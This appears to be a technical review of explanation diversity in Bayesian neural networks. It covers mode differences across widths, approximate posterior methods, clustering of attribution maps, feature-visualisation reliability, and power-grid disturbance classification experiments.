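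$$V_{\text{between}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k} \left\lVert \mu_k - \bar{\mu} \right\rVert^2, \qquad V_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{100\,K} \sum_{k,\,t} \left\lVert z_{k,t} - \mu_k \right\rVert^2$$

Here $K$ is 10, $\mu_k$ is the mapped image of the network at the centre of mode $k$, $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of these ten points, and $z_{k,t}$ is the mapped image of the $t$-th network drawn from that mode.

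As width increased, the differences between modes shrank and the differences within each mode grew. At 0.2 times the standard width, the images were poor, and each mode had its own colours and patterns. At the standard width, castle towers appeared, though the modes still differed in colour. At ten times the standard width, the modes overlapped and their images were hard to tell apart.

The same two trends appeared for the class "bird" on STL-10, another set of photographs, and for the digit 8 on SVHN, a set of house numbers. They also held when the larger ResNet34 or ResNet50 replaced the ResNet18 inside $g$. Five KFAC models pre-trained on ImageNet and five trained from scratch had similar images of trucks and similar diversity, so pre-training doesn't seem to influence the results much.

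Grinwald and colleagues link the shrinking differences between modes to the theory of the neural tangent kernel. The kernel is a function of two inputs that determines how much a training step on one changes the output for the other:

$$\Theta(x, x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta_p} \frac{\partial f_\theta(x')}{\partial \theta_p}$$

In an ordinary network, this function depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that it approaches a fixed function as the network's width goes to infinity. Networks with different random starts then learn by the same rule, so it makes sense that they end up more alike.

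The theory doesn't quite predict identical images. Even at infinite width, the networks' outputs before training are random, and some of that randomness can survive on inputs unlike the training examples, such as feature visualisations. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) point out a more basic mismatch. A network in this infinite limit no longer adapts its internal features to the data, whereas feature visualisation is useful because real networks do. Vyas and colleagues studied networks with a different scaling of weights and learning rates, which preserves feature learning at any width, and found that the variance due to the random start falls in inverse proportion to width. This matches the castle result more closely, but they stress that the consistency across widths depends on their scaling.

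Other measures also suggest that wide networks become more alike. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) compared networks by checking whether the same pairs of photographs produce similar activity in each. Networks trained from different starts scored as more similar the wider they were. The test uses neither generated images nor a learned distance. The similarity may be incomplete, because *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes a "block structure" in large networks, a run of layers with nearly the same activity, that differs from one trained network to another.

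Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that averaging the weights of two separately trained networks works if they are wide enough. For a ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width, this lowered accuracy by only about 2.7 percentage points. Despite this small loss, the two networks could still differ in what they respond to, because the averaged network behaves like an ensemble of the two.

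Grinwald and colleagues know of no theoretical explanation for the growing differences within a mode. Part of the growth could come from the formula, which measures distances from the central network's image rather than from the average of the sampled images. If all 100 sampled images were at the same point, one unit from the central network's image, the variance within the mode would be 1 even though the samples were identical. Measuring from the samples' average would remove this effect.

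### What averaging the modes gains

If the modes of a wide network are nearly the same, averaging their predictions should bring little benefit. The accuracy results fit this, since MultiSWAG's advantage over the average single mode was greatest at the standard width and fell as the networks became wider. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) proved a related result in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* for simplified models in which only the last layer learns. When each model has more features than there are training examples, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model.

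The results for calibration were different. A model is well calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Expected calibration error is computed by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. Averaging the modes increased this error at 0.2 and 0.7 times the standard width, but reduced it considerably at 2 and 10 times. Grinwald and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

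Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, offer a likely explanation. Averaging makes predictions less confident, which helps if the separate networks are overconfident and hurts if they are well calibrated or underconfident. In one of their CIFAR-100 experiments, averaging 20 SWAG networks raised the calibration error from 3.34% to 5.49%. They had trained those networks on blended images, which tends to make them underconfident. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) describes the same effect in forecasts of the El Niño climate cycle, where ensembles had a worse calibration error than almost all their members. The castle networks would fit this pattern if the wide ones were overconfident and the narrow ones were not. Calibration error can't confirm this because it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

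Averaging the ten modes still improves the predictions at ten times the standard width, where the modes' castle images are hard to tell apart. Averaging identical predictions would change nothing, so the modes must make different predictions at that width.

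## Do the differences show learned strategies or the choice of approximation?

Höhne and her co-authors have become more cautious about what the differences between sampled networks mean. In the abstract of the 2021 preprint, Bykov and colleagues wrote that they "uncover that BNNs implicitly employ multiple heterogeneous prediction strategies". In the 2025 version, they aim only to show how explanations vary, "without making claims about identifying ground-truth decision modes". But in its introduction they still write that the experiments revealed multiple strategies, and that "one can think of a mode as a prototypical prediction strategy".

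At the end of the 2025 paper, Bykov and colleagues list the lack of fidelity measures and user studies as limitations. In line with the cautious wording, they also say that their conclusions depend on the chosen approximation and may not reflect the modes of the true posterior.

Differences between maps are not enough to support the older claim. The sampled networks would have to be representative of the plausible ones, and the groups of similar maps would have to be separate rather than parts of a continuous range. For feature visualisation, the generated images would also have to reflect how a network responds to real photographs.

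### How well the samples represent the posterior

Dropout networks are altered copies of one trained network, so agreement among 95% of them doesn't show that 95% of plausible networks agree. Suppose half of all plausible horse classifiers rely on a watermark, and training is equally likely to produce either kind. An engineer who trains one network and samples it by dropout will probably find that nearly all the copies rely on the watermark, or that almost none do. Training a hundred networks separately would give an estimate much closer to the true share of 50%.

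Bykov and colleagues probably used MC dropout to sample copies of VGG16, the image network in the watermark test, as they did in another ImageNet experiment. In the standard version of VGG16, dropout acts only after the convolutional layers, which detect visual features. All copies sampled this way therefore detect the same features and differ only in how they combine them.

This matters less to someone who wants to check one network before using it. If the watermark stays relevant in nearly all the altered copies, that network needs fixing, whatever other networks might have learned. But the 95% figure is weak evidence of how often training on the same photographs would lead to the same fault.

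Staying near one solution may miss nothing new, because very different weights can compute the same function. Kobialka and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Posteriors in Neural Networks*, argue that methods that draw samples from the posterior step by step are not inherently at a disadvantage if they explore only a limited region.

This can happen through rescaling as well as through swapping hidden units. Suppose a ReLU unit receives an input of 3 through a weight of 2 and passes its output on through a weight of 5. It contributes 5 × (2 × 3) = 30. Doubling the first weight and halving the second gives 2.5 × (4 × 3), also 30. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) examine both kinds of symmetry in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*.

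The distance between two networks' weights is therefore poor evidence that they use different strategies. Höhne's methods largely avoid this problem because they compare what the networks compute. Two networks that compute the same function have the same gradient maps, and the same search produces the same feature visualisation for both.

### Do the approximations behave like Bayesian models?

A true Bayesian model retains what it learned from old data and changes its predictions only in response to new data. Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, tested whether common approximations do the same on synthetic regression problems and real image classification. The methods included the Laplace approximation; SWAG, the building block of MultiSWAG; variational inference, which fits a simple distribution by optimisation; and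 SGLD, which adds random noise to training steps to draw samples.

These methods updated inconsistently and forgot old data when new data arrived in stages. Pituk and colleagues write in their lay summary that the methods could also behave "as if they've seen new data when they haven't". They advise caution mainly for models that keep learning, and note that BNNs can still perform well when the data are fixed. Höhne's experiments use fixed data, so the failures don't invalidate them, but do make it harder to treat a share of sampled networks as a posterior probability.

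*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) proves that exact Bayesian updates do not forget, under certain assumptions. It concludes that Laplace and variational methods do forget because they do not update exactly, but inexact updating shows only that they might. The experiments by Pituk and colleagues are stronger evidence.

A follow-up that shares an author with that study gives a more mixed picture. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, measured coherence, which requires a model's current prediction to equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after an update:

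$$p_{\mathcal{D}}(y) = \sum_z p_{\mathcal{D}}(z)\; p_{\mathcal{D}+z}(y)$$

Here $z$ is a possible new observation, and $p_{\mathcal{D}+z}$ is the prediction after the model has been updated with it. Suppose a BNN gives one photograph a "horse" probability of 0.6 and a second photograph a "horse" probability of 0.5. If the first probability would then become 0.8 or 0.4, depending on what the second photograph shows, the average is 0.6 and the model is coherent. If it would become 0.9 or 0.5, the average is 0.7, and the model is incoherent because its prediction rises on average before any real data have arrived.

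To compare models, the authors divide the square of this average shift by the variance of the shifts. In the incoherent example, the shifts are +0.3 and −0.1, so the ratio is 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.25. On real tabular data, a Laplace approximation that kept the relationships between all pairs of weights was nearly coherent. But on a set of simulated classification problems, none of the eight approximate models, which included Laplace approximations, deep ensembles and MC dropout, behaved like an exact Bayesian model. Two formulas for choosing new training data, which always agree for a coherent model, disagreed in 26% to 80% of decisions.

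Even a coherent approximation may misrepresent the variety of explanations. Reason and colleagues found that ordinary logistic regression was about as coherent as the Laplace approximations, but it has only one set of weights and so gives only one explanation map per input. Coherence tests check predictions, and no similar test exists for how often different explanations appear.

Chen and colleagues describe the same gap mathematically in their general framework. Let $P_x$ be the distribution of maps under the true posterior and $Q_x$ the distribution under the approximation. For a single-number summary that changes no faster than the maps themselves, the error after $T$ samples is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than:

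$$W_1(P_x, Q_x) + D\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2T}}$$

$W_1$ is a distance between the two distributions, and $D$ is the largest possible distance between two maps. Increasing the number of networks from 100 to 10,000 makes the second term ten times smaller but leaves the first unchanged. Estimating the first term would require a good reference for the true distribution of maps, which is not available.

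The framework also gives a guarantee for percentile maps, again only for new networks drawn from the same sampler. At any one pixel, the range between the 5th and 95th of 100 ordered scores contains a new network's score with a probability of 90/101, or about 89%. A guarantee based on dropout copies therefore doesn't cover a network trained from a different start, even if the range is narrow.

### When is a cluster a strategy?

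A clustering program can divide a continuous range as easily as it can find separate groups. If 100 networks put shares of their relevance on a watermark that are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, k-means with two clusters will cut the range in the middle. The average maps will have 75% and 25% of their relevance on the watermark, which could look like a "watermark strategy" and an "animal strategy", although there is no gap between the two groups of networks. The method that produced the seven trousers clusters chooses a likely number of clusters from the data, which helps but doesn't test whether the groups are separate.

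Chen and colleagues' study of deployed classifiers for electrical signals is a good example. They drew 500 networks from a Laplace approximation, which has a single peak, and used each network to explain the same signal. K-means sorted the resulting maps into five clusters, which they call distinct modes of explanation. But they also report that the relevance shifts "gradually" away from the disturbance from one cluster to the next, as one would expect if K-means had divided a continuous range.

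Networks sampled from a weight distribution with a single peak may still use separate strategies. A network's output depends non-linearly on its weights, so a small change in the weights can cause a large change in the explanation map. One peak can therefore produce separate clusters of maps, and networks from different peaks can produce the same map.

The evidence would be stronger if the real maps showed a clearer gap between groups than artificial maps generated from one bell-shaped distribution with the same overall spread. The groups should also reappear with a new set of sampled networks and a different attribution method.

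The most direct test is to alter the image and measure how each network's "horse" score changes. If one cluster relies on the watermark and another on the animal, removing the watermark should lower the score much more in the first cluster, and covering the animal should lower it much more in the second. If the effects instead varied smoothly from network to network, it would be more accurate to say that the networks rely on the same features to different degrees.

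### Do generated images reflect behaviour on photographs?

Feature visualisation raises a further problem, because the search can end at an image unlike any photograph. Two networks could have identical "farm" scores for every real photograph, while one of them also has a part that responds strongly to a striped pattern that never occurs in photographs. The search would probably find stripes in that network and barns in the other, even though their scores never differ in use.

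Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks much like this in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*. They added circuits that made feature visualisations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks processed natural images. They also found that unmanipulated networks process feature visualisations very differently from natural images. This second finding matters more here because nobody had manipulated the farm networks.

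Höhne has worked on this weakness herself. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024), which she published with Dilyara Bareeva, Kirill Bykov and others, shows how to replace a unit's feature visualisation with a chosen image without changing the network's architecture and with little effect on its performance. A convincing image therefore does not by itself establish what a network responds to in normal use.

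The farm experiment provides a good answer to this objection. The researchers used the images to predict which object, when pasted into real photographs, would correct the networks' answers, and the predictions were right in all three reported cases. This is some evidence even without control patches, because a pattern unrelated to natural images would be unlikely to suggest the right object each time.

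This defence covers only the images the authors tested this way. The diversity ranking and the castle experiment compare large numbers of images without checking whether the networks also respond differently to real photographs. Holding the search settings fixed rules out some artefacts, but not those that come from a network's own response to unnatural images. A researcher could check for these by choosing pairs of networks with very different images and testing whether the networks also react differently when the same objects are added to photographs.

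### Later tests on ocean and power-grid data

Other researchers have since applied the approach to scientific and technical data. An early example is *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Clare, Sonnewald and colleagues, 2022), which applies it to predictions of ocean dynamics. Work on power grids from 2026 allows a stricter test because the researchers generate the signals themselves and know exactly where each disturbance is.

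In an April 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues classify 15 kinds of disturbance in a voltage signal, such as a sag (a temporary drop) or flicker (a repeated variation in strength). They use occlusion, an attribution method that sets one stretch of the signal to zero at a time and records how far the class probability falls. They use a Laplace approximation to sample 100 other networks from one trained network.

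The 5th-percentile maps put 69.1% of their relevance on the disturbance, compared with 67.1% for the original network's map. The gain is small but consistent across five test sets, and much larger for some classes. The share rose from 58% to 64% for sags and from 45% to 61% for swells (temporary increases), but fell from 34% to 32% for interruptions. The signal is already close to zero during an interruption, so setting it to zero changes little, and the attribution method limits the result regardless of what the networks have learned.

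The spread of the sampled networks was partly the researchers' choice. They multiplied the data's contribution to the precision of the Laplace distribution by $10^{11}$ so that the sampled networks would match the original network's accuracy and uncertainty on held-out data. Where that contribution dominates, the factor makes the distribution about 300,000 times narrower. The goal is reasonable, but a different factor could change how much the explanations vary. The paper's sensitivity tests vary only the number of samples and the length of the occluded stretch.

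The choice of approximation also affects which maps look best. The May 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues uses a smaller network and noisy signals instead of clean ones. Both papers report how well the average map overlaps with the disturbance, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Source of the map | April paper | May paper |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.718 | 0.651 |
| Laplace | 0.700 | 0.652 |
| MC dropout | 0.688 | 0.649 |
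| Deep ensemble | 0.699 | 0.671 |

The ensemble does worse than a single network in April and better in May. The April paper attributes the difference to the smaller network and to the use of average maps instead of percentiles. But the April column also shows average maps, so the network, the noise or some other part of the set-up must matter too. The May result also depends on the measure, since the ensemble puts a smaller share of its relevance on the disturbance than the single network does (60.1% against 61.3%).

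Some attribution methods add variation of their own. LIME, for example, explains a prediction by testing random alterations of the input, so it can give two different maps for the same network. Chen and colleagues split the variance of a score $R$ accordingly:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \operatorname{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid \theta]\big) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid \theta)\big]$$

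The first term comes from differences between networks and the second from the randomness of LIME. Their experiment runs LIME once per sampled network, so it can't separate the two. Running LIME several times on each network would separate them. LRP and gradients don't have this randomness, so the problem doesn't affect Höhne's attribution maps.

### Explanations can differ when uncertainty does not

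The April paper also gives evidence about the link between diversity and uncertainty. Three sampled networks correctly classified a signal as "flicker with sag", with similar accuracy and predictive entropy, but one network's map highlighted the sag, another's the flicker and the third's both. Chen and colleagues have found a real case like the invented horse example.

This doesn't contradict the correlation of 0.83 between image diversity and entropy. That correlation is across whole sets of 100 networks, and even a strong one allows for exceptions within a set. But low uncertainty isn't a substitute for comparing the explanations.

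A second experiment, which tested how well different measures separate unfamiliar signals from familiar ones, supports the same conclusion. Some of the unfamiliar signals had a base frequency of 47 or 52 Hz instead of 50, and others came from a real power network. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Mutual information is the part of the entropy that comes from disagreement, and the last column uses the average gap between the 5th and 95th percentile maps.

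| Unfamiliar signals | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Spread of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 Hz | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 52 Hz | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Real recordings | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The predictions became less certain for the wrong frequencies, while the explanations varied about as much as usual. The explanations varied more for the real recordings, although the networks' predictions hardly disagreed more than before. If the spread of explanations were just another measure of uncertainty, it should rise and fall with the other measures.

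The evidence is limited. The 104 real signals include up to four from the same recording, and the authors say that practical use would require larger field datasets. The spread is also an absolute measure. If occlusion has twice the effect on every network's output, the gap between percentiles doubles even though the networks disagree no more in relative terms. Dividing the spread by the average relevance, one of the summaries in the May paper, would help show whether the networks disagree more about the evidence in real recordings.
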